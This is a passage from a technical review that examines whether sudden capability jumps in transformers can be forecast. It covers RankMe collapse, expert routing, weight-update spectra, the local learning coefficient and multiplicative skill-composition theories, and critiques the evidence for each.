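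The drop in entropy marks when learning happened, but it came in the same window as the drop in loss, so it gave no clear advance warning. Low entropy also shows only that attention is concentrated, not that it is focused on the right inputs.

The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions before converting the scores to weights. With this bonus, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the bonus learned the task in fewer than 1,000. The task was hardest with a mid-range number of relevant inputs, perhaps because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight inputs out of 16 but only 560 ways to choose three.

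In another task, each output depended on only three neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. When each row had 512 cells, no ordinary network made progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Networks with more attention heads also did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so extra heads raise the chance of finding it. This might help explain why larger Pythia models acquire abilities sooner, although those models also differ in other ways.

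### Heads chosen after the event

The experiments support different causal claims:

| Ability | Order in time | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar in BERT (Chen and colleagues) | Attention first | Partial: suppression lowered accuracy but left it above chance | No: more syntactic attention did not improve grammar |
| Recall of biographies (Zucchet and colleagues) | Attention first | Not established: a recurrent network had the same phases | Enough to remove the plateau, but the facts still had to be learned |
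| Copying and related tasks in Pythia (Baherwani and colleagues) | Same interval between checkpoints | Not established by the patch | Enough to bring out the answer when the rest of the network was ready |

Barez and colleagues cite the first two cases as evidence that monitoring a model's internals could reveal an ability earlier than testing its behaviour. In both experiments, researchers changed attention during training, which reveals more about how an ability develops than removing parts of a finished model does.

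The Pythia heads are the furthest from being an early warning, because Baherwani and colleagues could select them only after a later checkpoint had solved the task, and selected them by their effect on the same prompt. When they repeated the selection on different copying prompts for the 410-million-parameter models, an average of only 6 of the top 16 heads were the same. This is far more than chance would produce, but the overlap ranged from 2 to 10 heads across runs. The ability also appeared at different training steps for different prompts.

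Before the ability appears, a forecaster would have to decide which signal to watch. For copying, attention to the previous token is an obvious candidate because one of the selected heads had learned to do this, but it was the signal that gave false alarms in Howe's experiments.

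## Can a general measurement of a network give warning when the mechanism is unknown?

No general measurement has yet given reliable warning of a particular ability. Such measurements are appealing because forecasters can calculate them for any network without first choosing which attention heads to watch, a choice that Baherwani and colleagues could make only after the ability had appeared. Some of these measurements do change around when a mechanism forms, and researchers have used one to find a circuit they did not know about. But the evidence that they change beforehand is weaker than it looks.

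### Effective rank

To calculate effective rank, a researcher runs many inputs through a model, collects the lists of numbers that one layer produces, and stacks them into a table with one row per input. The table's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. RankMe, the version that appears most often in this research, turns these values into shares and combines them:

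pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ · log pₖ)

| Singular values | Directions with any spread | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 10, 6, 3, 1 | 4 | 3.13 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.80 |

The last table of inputs extends in four directions, but it lies so close to a single line that its RankMe is below 2.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, used the measure to choose among image networks trained without labels. Across 110 networks, a higher rank usually went with better classification, but the network with the highest rank was not always the best. They concluded that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and that one should compare ranks only between runs of the same training method. They measured only finished networks, so their results don't show whether rank changes before an ability appears.

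### A collapse that comes before everything

Billa (2026) studied timing in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* by training transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing, sorting, parity, addition, multiplication and finding remainders. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model size. A model counted as having acquired a task once its accuracy stayed at 50 per cent or more for three checkpoints in a row, which happened in 142 of the combinations.

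For each task, Billa calculated RankMe from the last layer's output on 200 examples. RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. Billa counted the low point as a precursor if it came before the model acquired the task. Billa reports that this happened at every model size and with all three seeds for addition, multiplication and remainders, which the paper classes as hard, but one of the appendix tables gives a rate of 89 per cent at two of the sizes.

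The rule makes this result almost unavoidable. The rank collapsed in the same early window for every task, and Billa classed tasks as hard because models took thousands of steps to learn them. Anything that happens around step 500 will come before most of these abilities. In all of Billa's runs, for example, the learning rate rose gradually until step 1,000 and then began to fall. This change has nothing to do with any particular task, yet by Billa's own record of when each model acquired each hard task, it does exactly as well as RankMe:

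| Parameters | RankMe's low point came first | End of the learning-rate rise came first |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 89% | 89% |

A precursor must also be absent when no ability follows. Billa measured RankMe in Pythia on a logical deduction task, which requires putting several items in order. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored zero up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at the end of training. Its rank had reached its low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, which Billa describes as a lead of about 49,000 steps. But the rank of the 410-million-parameter model also reached its low point at step 32, and that model's accuracy never rose above 28 per cent before falling to 4 per cent. A forecaster who raised an alarm at the collapse would have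 been wrong about the smaller model. The forecaster would also have raised an alarm for all seven easier benchmarks Billa tested, where rank reached its low point between steps 32 and 256.

The depth of the collapse separated hard tasks from easy ones, but it did not predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

### What the collapse might mean

Billa offers a mechanistic explanation for one task, remainders. RankMe fell to about 2 on this task at every model size, and Billa connects this with the circle on which Nanda and colleagues' network placed its numbers, since a circle needs two dimensions. I doubt this explanation because the low point came within the first 1,000 steps, whereas the models needed 3,500 to 6,500 steps to acquire the middle level of the task. The finished network that Nanda and colleagues decoded also used five frequencies, each with its own sine and cosine,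 so it needed more than two dimensions. A simpler possibility is that a model early in training gives nearly the same answer to every example of a task, which would make its last layer's outputs nearly identical. That would fit Billa's finding that the collapse was always deepest in the layers closest to the output.

Billa also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal representations. Just before the smallest model learned to reverse five tokens, it got 2 per cent of answers right, while a probe identified 83 per cent of the individual tokens. Some of this gap arises because the model was scored on whole answers and the probe on single tokens. If errors were independent, 83 per cent accuracy per token would give only 39 per cent of whole answers right. Probes can also do well on networks with random weights, as Billa notes, because they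 learn part of the task themselves.

Showing that the collapse matters would require preventing it for a single task and checking whether the model then learned that task later or not at all. Billa ran a cruder test, holding one layer's weights fixed during the first 1,000 steps. With one seed, fixing the output layer delayed the learning of three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, and fixing the input layer made it happen 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, fixing either layer delayed it. Billa accepts that these results are not reliable causal evidence.

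### Routes through a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router's choices show which parts of the model each input used. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, analysed these choices at ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters.

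They defined an input's pathway as the list of experts it used in each layer, in order of importance, stopping once they accounted for 70 per cent of the routing weight. The pathway distance between two inputs is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. If one input uses experts 3 and 1, then 7, then 2, and another uses 3 and 1, then 4, then 2, the distance is 1.

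Pathway consistency describes a single input. Each expert has a list of numbers that the router uses to decide which tokens to send to it. Averaging these lists, weighted by how much the input used each expert, gives a summary e of the routing in each layer. The formula compares neighbouring layers by the cosine of the angle between their summaries:

C = 1 − average over layers of [cos(e in this layer, e in the next) / largest such cosine]

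As printed, C is lower for smoother routes, but the paper's results treat higher consistency as smoother, and so does the table below. It gives the correlation of each measure with test accuracy across checkpoints:

| Subject | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 |
| Common sense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
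| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

As accuracy improved, related inputs took more similar routes and each route became smoother. Training loss had no such consistent relationship with accuracy.

These correlations are based on very few checkpoints. Several of the rank correlations that Li and colleagues report are 0.9487, 0.9747 or 0.9856, the values that four, five and six checkpoints give when they are in perfect order apart from one tie. With so few checkpoints, almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with accuracy. Li and colleagues also used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the correlations can't show that routing changed first.

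Pathway distance would also be hard to use for forecasting, because a low value could mean either that the model has learned shared methods or that it has learned nothing. The distance was low at the start of training, when nearly all inputs took the same route, then rose, and fell again later. Another problem is that Li and colleagues calculated their measures on text that the model had "memorised", meaning that its loss was low and stayed close to its value at the last checkpoint. Such text cannot be identified until training ends. The word "memorised" is also misleading, since OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once and could have a low loss on a passage before training on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from memorisation by repetition.

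It is still plausible that related inputs come to share experts, and two checks support this. Distances between mathematics and code inputs showed no steady decline, so routes were not becoming more alike everywhere. How evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in distance. But no routes were changed to test whether sharing experts causes the improvement. If it does, forcing related inputs through different experts should undo the improvement. The paper's mathematical argument does not replace that test, because it assumes a one-layer model whose routing never changes.

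### The directions in which weights move

One can also measure how the weights are changing, which works for any architecture. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, takes a few successive changes to a network's attention weights, makes each one a row of a table, and calculates the table's singular values. If they are 5, 4 and 1, the weights are moving mainly in two directions. The main quantity is the gap between the second and third:

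g = σ₂² − σ₃²

In this example g is 15. If σ₂ then falls to 1.2, g falls to 0.44, and only one direction stands out.

Xu tested this on several tasks that show grokking, including modular arithmetic, bracket matching and translating commands into actions. In twelve modular arithmetic runs, the gap was on average 40 times smaller when the network began to generalise than early in training. Across all the tasks, all 24 runs with weight decay generalised, while only one of 24 without it did. According to Xu, the changes in the gap preceded every grokking event in these experiments.

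The comparison can't separate the gap from weight decay. Someone who knew only whether a run used weight decay could have predicted the outcome in 47 of the 48 runs before the first training step. A fairer test would keep weight decay on and compare networks that generalise with networks that do not. Nanda and colleagues had networks of both kinds, since those they trained on too few number pairs did not generalise.

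Lead time cannot be assessed either, because Xu measured the fall in the gap up to the step at which the network generalised, and that requires already knowing the step. In the bracket and command tasks, the gap also shrank without weight decay, but more gradually. When Xu looked at the singular values of the weights themselves, a gap closed before grokking in modular arithmetic but opened after it in bracket matching. If either kind of change can count as the signal, a researcher looking back over a run is likely to find one.

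Xu comes closest to a mechanism by estimating how much each direction of movement contributed to learning, in one network at nine points in training. The correlation between the theory's ranking of the directions and their estimated effect on the loss was 0.75 with a window of 30 checkpoints, but only 0.21 with a window of 10. Xu calls this a causal test, but estimated the effects with a linear approximation rather than by removing a direction and continuing to train. Even if a direction is important, someone would still have to work out what the network computes with it.

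Signals from the loss curve take even less computation to obtain. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Notsawo and colleagues that identified oscillations in the early training loss as predictors of later grokking. Here too, it would be best to compare runs with the same settings, because a setting such as the learning rate could affect both the oscillations and the grokking. The oscillations also don't indicate what the network is about to learn. Success in a retrospective analysis is a poor guide to how such signals perform in a strict test, and one spectral probe that needs no labels has already failed a preregistered test.

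### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

The local learning coefficient has the most developed theory behind it. Suppose that someone changes a network's weights slightly in every possible way and keeps only the changes that raise the loss by no more than a small tolerance ε. These changes fill a volume V, which shrinks as the tolerance does:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ:

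| Loss near the minimum | Volume is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | ε | 1 |
| u² (v has no effect) | ε^½ | ½ |
| u⁴ (v has no effect) | ε^¼ | ¼ |

An ordinary weight adds one half to the coefficient, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A network whose loss is insensitive to many changes in its weights therefore has a low coefficient, even if it has many weights.

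Nobody can calculate this volume for a real network. Researchers estimate λ by taking many small random steps around the current weights, with a pull towards low loss and towards the starting point:

estimate of λ = n · β · (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the current weights)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The theory assumes that the current weights are at a minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, say that they can't guarantee the estimated values but have reason to trust their order.

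The reason to expect jumps comes from Bayesian statistics, where a solution becomes more probable as a quantity called its free energy falls:

free energy ≈ n · loss + λ · log n

For example, a simple solution with a loss of 2.10 and a coefficient of 50 has a lower free energy than a more complex one with a loss of 2.00 and a coefficient of 100, but only up to about 4,200 examples. Beyond that, the complex solution has the lower free energy. As data accumulated, a Bayesian learner would switch from the simple solution to the complex one quite suddenly, and the coefficient would double. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so this is an analogy rather than a prediction.

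### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed the coefficient through the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward blocks. They smoothed the curve, marked a boundary wherever it was briefly flat, and then looked for changes inside the model between the boundaries:

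| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed, and the coefficient fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the in-context learning score improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found nothing significant |

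Stage boundaries drawn from a single coefficient, without any information about attention heads, line up impressively well with the formation of the induction circuit. Other seeds gave similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues consider a causal link between the coefficient and these changes not yet established.

The fall at step 6,500 would have been hard to use as a warning of the induction heads that appeared 2,000 steps later. Someone watching the run would have recognised the flat spot only after the curve had moved on, and nothing in the curve pointed to induction. A fall also doesn't reliably mean that an ability is on the way. In a second model, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, the coefficient fell for most of training while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers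 passing through the network, had shrunk to zero, and the researchers suspect that this explains part of the fall.

Billa estimated the coefficient in the smallest of the six transformers and found that it peaked around step 400 and then declined, with no separate event before each ability. Billa concludes that the coefficient tracks transitions but doesn't predict them, and cites a 2026 study of grokking by Cullen and colleagues for the same conclusion. But the contrast with RankMe is less clear than Billa suggests. The smallest model learned its first hard task at step 1,600, so by the rule Billa applied to RankMe, a peak at step 400 would count as preceding every hard task the model learned. Barez and colleagues also find that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

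### From one number to a circuit

The coefficient is much more informative when measured separately for each part of a network. Wang and colleagues studied the same small language model, varying the weights of one attention head at a time while holding the rest fixed. They could also estimate the coefficient on a particular kind of text, such as code, to see how much a head mattered for that text.

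The 16 heads began with similar curves that later separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the heads' roles: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, induction, and predicting common sequences of tokens. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients had memorised more such sequences. The two induction heads ended training with almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialise in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, they found that this one did matter more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

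They then used the method to look for something unknown. A one-layer transformer can predict only fairly simple sequences, so they had one generate text and measured each head's coefficient on it. From around the time that previous-token heads formed, the coefficients on this simple text fell relative to those on ordinary text. Some of the heads with the largest relative drop were first-layer heads whose only known role was to predict common sequences. This was surprising because they seemed to have kept that role throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads had stopped predicting some simple sequences and started contributing to second-layer heads' predictions of harder ones.

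Disabling heads at different checkpoints supported the guess. One of the first-layer heads mattered for other sequences at step 8,500 and for closing brackets at the end of training. The stronger test was path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. The researchers removed the first-layer heads' contribution to a second-layer head that closes brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at the stage of training where the researchers had expected the heads to change roles. By the end of training, the same intervention had little effect on brackets that were not nested, which the second-layer head could handle without that contribution.

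This is the clearest case in which a general measurement has led to a specific mechanism. The coefficient showed where and when to look, but the evidence for the circuit came from the interventions. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to the same model. They disturbed each head's weights, measured how each token's loss varied together with the overall loss, and plotted tokens with similar patterns across the heads close together. Tokens in repeated phrases separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed during training. Spaces and line breaks also separated, which led the researchers to a structure for counting them that nobody had noticed in this much-studied model. The pattern was similar with all four seeds.

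Neither discovery served as a warning. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the heads' coefficients developed over all of training. But anyone training another such model can now check whether first-layer heads have begun to supply input to the bracket-closing head.

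## Can a jump be explained by the simpler skills an ability combines?

The simpler skills an ability combines can partly explain a jump. A model's score on a task that needs several skills can stay near zero while each skill improves steadily, then rise quickly once all of them are fairly reliable. Anyone who knew the skills could test them separately and forecast the ability without looking inside the network. But multiplying the success rates of skills inside the model produces the same shape of curve as multiplying the success rates of tokens in its answer, so a steep curve doesn't show that separate skills exist.

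### Four skills at once

Suppose that solving a word problem takes four skills: reading the question, choosing the operation, calculating, and writing the answer in the required form. If they fail independently, the chance of solving the problem is

P = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

In this made-up example, every skill gains 15 points from one model size to the next:

| Model size | Reading | Choosing | Calculating | Writing | Average | Product |
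|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The product gains 9, 18 and then 34 points, so it rises faster each time but does not jump abruptly. A sharper jump requires more skills, or one skill that develops later than the others. If the largest model could calculate correctly only 5 per cent of the time, it would solve 4 per cent of the problems, and that figure would rise to 65 per cent as soon as calculation caught up with the other skills.

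### The small blue triangle

In the best-known experiment on this idea, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023) trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. The hardest test was a small blue triangle, which differs from the nearest training examples in two properties.

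The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass through the data. It learned to use blue in the easier new combinations around the 20th pass, and in the small blue triangle around the 40th. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities from classifiers that judged its shape, colour and size. For the small blue triangle, this product jumped late, while an additive score improved more smoothly. They suggest that the same multiplication partly explains emergent abilities in large models.

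New combinations appeared in a similar order when the researchers added background colour as a fourth property. The pattern held only partly for photographs of faces, where the model learned one new combination before some of those it had trained on.

This experiment involves multiplication because the researchers defined the score as a product. The model learned colour last, so the jump mostly reflects the late arrival of that one skill. The timing also suggests that the skills were not independent. The model could draw other new shapes in blue about 20 passes before it could draw a small blue triangle, so its success with blue depended on what else it had to draw.

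Okawa and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which each of n skills has a chance p of being learned at every step, independently of the rest, and is never lost:

chance of having all n skills by step t = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, the number of steps needed is:

| Skills | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 69 | 230 |
| 4 | 83 | 183 | 364 |
| 16 | 200 | 315 | 501 |

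Adding skills delays the climb but doesn't shorten it. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 220 steps with one skill and 300 with sixteen. The climb is shorter only relative to the wait before it, so it looks steeper on a logarithmic axis. These figures are averages over many runs. In any single run of this model, the ability appears in one step, when the last skill is acquired.

### From lower loss to combinations of skills

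*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from the pretraining loss instead of from known skills. It uses a graph with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. Each text is linked to the k skills needed to understand it, which are drawn at random.

Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text. In one example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the question is who feared violence. Answering requires grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations. A reader is certain of the answer, so if a model splits its probability between the two groups, all of its loss on the question is avoidable. Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on such questions closely tracks the model's avoidable loss on ordinary text.

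Suppose that the model makes a mistake on a share θ of the texts. Those mistakes could fall mostly on a few skills, but random links make extreme concentration very unlikely. Let α be the share of skills that the guarantee may leave out, and let x be the share of links from misunderstood texts that lead to them. Concentration above x is ruled out if

k · θ · [x · log(x/α) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/(1 − α))] > H(θ)

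where H(θ) = −θ · log θ − (1 − θ) · log(1 − θ) reflects the number of ways to choose which texts go wrong. For all the other skills, mistakes then affect at most xθ/α of the texts that need them. Leaving out a fifth of the skills gives these limits:

| Texts misunderstood | Skills per text | Limit on each remaining skill's affected texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 31% |
| 10% | 16 | 24% |
| 5% | 8 | 16% |

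Arora and Goyal extend this to pairs of skills by joining the texts two at a time. A joined text needs 16 skills, or eight random pairs, and the model makes a mistake on it at most twice as often as on a single text. If the model goes from misunderstanding 10 per cent of single texts to 5 per cent, it makes mistakes on at most 10 per cent of joined texts. The 31 per cent limit that applied to single skills before the improvement therefore now applies to pairs.

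The theory uses a scaling law in which ten times the parameters and data roughly halve the avoidable loss. A model needs one such tenfold increase to handle pairs of skills as well as it handled single skills, two for groups of four, and three for groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² groups of eight, so a model trained on 10¹³ tokens can't have seen most of them. The theory explains how a model could combine skills in ways absent from its training text, but it predicts gradual improvement rather than a jump.

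The theory depends most on the assumption that texts mix skills at random, but real texts on a specialised subject repeatedly use the same skills together. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster. It also can't identify which skills are in the share it leaves out, and these could easily include a rare ability that a forecaster cares about.

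### The order in which 91 tasks appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested how skills relate to their combinations in real pretraining runs. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying, making a plural or translating a word, and 38 composite ones. In one composite task, the model must give the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model, in four families of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

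The order was similar across models. Copying came first, then simple changes to letters, changes to word forms, translation, and finally harder reasoning and many composites. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite ability emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. If success on the composite were the product of success on its parts, it could never score higher than either part, so it could never pass the same threshold first. The 22 exceptions (29 per cent) conflict with that rule.

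Some exceptions may come from the tasks. All three composites that preceded both of their parts involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses whole sentences, while the composites use single words, which may be easier. A model can also find the first letter of the Spanish word for "hello" without translating, because "hola" starts with the same letter. The 54 orderly cases only weakly support the product rule, because ties and composites that never passed the threshold also count as orderly. Liu and colleagues didn't check whether a composite's accuracy equalled the product of its parts' accuracies.

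Agreement between models depends on what counts as having learned a task:

| Threshold | Mean rank correlation | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

A threshold set relative to each model's best accuracy marks different events in different models. A model whose accuracy on a task peaks at 6 per cent reaches half its best at 3 per cent, perhaps very early and by luck, while one that peaks at 90 per cent has to reach 45 per cent. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold marks when the underlying computation starts to work, possibly because a circuit has formed.

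Fixed thresholds may also raise the agreement between models. Tasks that a model never learned all tie for last place, so two models that fail the same hard tasks will agree on part of the order regardless of when they learned the rest. Some of the 0.81 agreement may therefore come from both models failing the same tasks.

The timing is easier to change. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logic before training it on ordinary text. It reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent on 17 of the simple and composite tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model without the logic training. Another model, trained first on artificial bracket languages, finished with the same perplexity as the logic model, 11.074, but averaged 80.3 per cent on the tasks against the logic model's 87.4. The two models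 had equal loss on the same text but different levels of skill, which is a difficulty for a theory that derives skills from loss.

### Predicting the curve of a task left out

Liu and colleagues then asked whether a model's internal activations show how it learned a composite task. For each task, they averaged the activations over prompts the model answered correctly to get a task vector, similar to the function vectors behind few-shot learning. They left out one composite at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with vectors similar to the composite's.

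Across models, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, and the typical error was 7 to 20 points of accuracy. One of the best predictions, for translating French into English capitals in one model, was off by less than 2 points.

When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the typical error grew by 13.5 points on average. In the largest model, the error more than doubled although the correlation rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. Correlation doesn't depend on the height of a curve, so predictions from simple tasks could have roughly the right shape and still be too high or too low. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that composite tasks have something in common that their parts lack.

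The method can fill in a missing curve for a task that resembles many others, but it cannot predict an ability that no checkpoint has yet shown. The vectors come from correct answers, so the model must already be able to do the task at least sometimes. The method also needs the other tasks' scores at every point where it makes a prediction.

### When good parts fail together

Trained language models sometimes follow the product rule quite well. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 instructions for a single text, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Failures on different instructions were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07.

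Averaging over models can hide whether the success rates for individual instructions multiply to give the success rate for all of them, so this rule has to be tested within one model. With eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41 per cent of the time and all eight 5.7 per cent of the time, far more than the 0.08 per cent obtained by raising 0.41 to the eighth power. Differences between models can produce such a gap even when failures are independent. If half the models followed each instruction 82 per cent of the time and the other half never followed any, the average would also be 41 per cent, but about 10 per cent of attempts would satisfy all eight.

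In other cases the product rule fails badly. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught language models small skills by placing 20 learned input vectors in front of the text, while the models' weights stayed fixed. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, and another swaps neighbouring digits. Most of the skills worked almost perfectly alone, and pairs succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time when the model applied them in two separate calls. When the model had to apply both in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent. On the digit tasks, accuracy for all 27 ordered pairs was significantly below the product of the two skills' separate success rates in each of four models.

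The same skills worked well with operations they had been paired with in training. That success didn't carry over to other versions of the same operations. In one model, replacing an operation with a separately trained version cut median accuracy from 98 to 12.7 per cent, although the replacement worked well alone. Skills that a model learns together in pretraining may combine better than these did, but the experiment shows that skills that work well alone don't always work well together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory.

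Combining may itself be a skill. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that models need to recognise that a task is composite and match each skill to the right step. In the word-problem example this adds a fifth factor:

P = c · p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

If c is 0.1, the largest model in the table solves 6.5 per cent of the problems instead of 65. A late rise in c would produce a jump that tests of the four skills could not predict.

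### Two products with one shape

The formula for an answer of several tokens, p^L, is also a product. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each token right, it gets a four-token answer fully right 66 per cent of the time. It does equally well on a one-token answer that depends on four internal skills, each 90 per cent reliable. If token accuracy and skill reliability improve in the same way as models grow, the two curves are identical, and curve fitting cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

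If the first explanation is right, marking each token separately removes the jump, and the jump doesn't depend on computations combining inside the model. If the second is right, several computations inside the model must all work before it gets even one token right, so marking tokens separately may not remove the jump.

Shortening the answer to one token is a useful first check. If the answer's probability still rises steeply, its length can't be the reason. But a single component that forms abruptly could also cause the rise, so this doesn't establish that the ability combines several skills.

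Activation patching would provide stronger evidence. The second model in the table solves 13 per cent of the problems. Suppose researchers find where it stores the result of its calculation and replace that value with the correct one. If the model's success rate is the product of its success rates on the separate skills, removing the factor of 0.50 should raise it to 25 per cent. Correcting the model's reading of the question as well should raise it to 39 per cent. If only the length of the answer matters, supplying the correct first token should remove that token's factor, but replacing the internal value should not. Researchers would have to repeat the test at several checkpoints, because skills can separate or merge during training.

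None of these studies ran that test on a language model during pretraining. Singh and colleagues came closest with their ready-made parts of the induction circuit, but those parts were not independent skills, because they held back one another's growth. The simple multiplicative account leaves out this effect on learning.

### Why the parts are hard to list beforehand

Anwar and colleagues note that researchers could forecast an ability accurately if they had a valid list of the simpler skills it combines and each skill improved predictably. They expect that such a list will be unavailable for many abilities of interest, and they ask how anyone could find one or judge its accuracy.

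After a jump, someone can always invent a list of simpler skills that would explain it. Suppose a score jumps from 0.01 to 66 per cent. The fourth roots of those numbers are 10 and 90 per cent, so four imaginary skills that each improve from 10 to 90 per cent would explain the jump. A list is informative only if someone names the skills in advance, tests each one separately and predicts the combined score from the results.

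A model may also use different steps from those a person would use. *When Skills Fail to Compose* cites research showing that models sometimes compute a two-step function through the intermediate result and sometimes without it. A model that goes directly from "run" to "RUNNING" may never represent "running", so testing the first step would do little to predict when the whole ability will appear.

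Even with a correct list of skills, a forecast needs precise measurements of each one. If four skills each have a true success rate of 0.80 but are measured at 0.85, multiplying the rates gives a forecast of 52 per cent instead of 41, and the relative error grows with the number of skills. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether an approximate list would be good enough to predict the model size at which an ability appears.

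## Why do networks learn in steps while their average loss falls smoothly?

A network's average loss can fall smoothly even if the network learns everything in steps, because the average combines the losses on thousands of skills learned at different times. Multiplying the success rates of several skills has the opposite effect and makes a curve steeper. Averaging does not explain why the steps occur. One theory assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible units, another derives the steps from the equations of training, and a third derives them from the way separate facts link up.

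### Indivisible units of skill

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method for continuing a list of numbers, and a model either has it or doesn't. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th quantum helps to predict this share of tokens:

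pₖ = k^(−(α + 1)) / ζ(α + 1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α + 1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) · (share of tokens that need a later quantum)

L ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α + 1)) · n^(−α)

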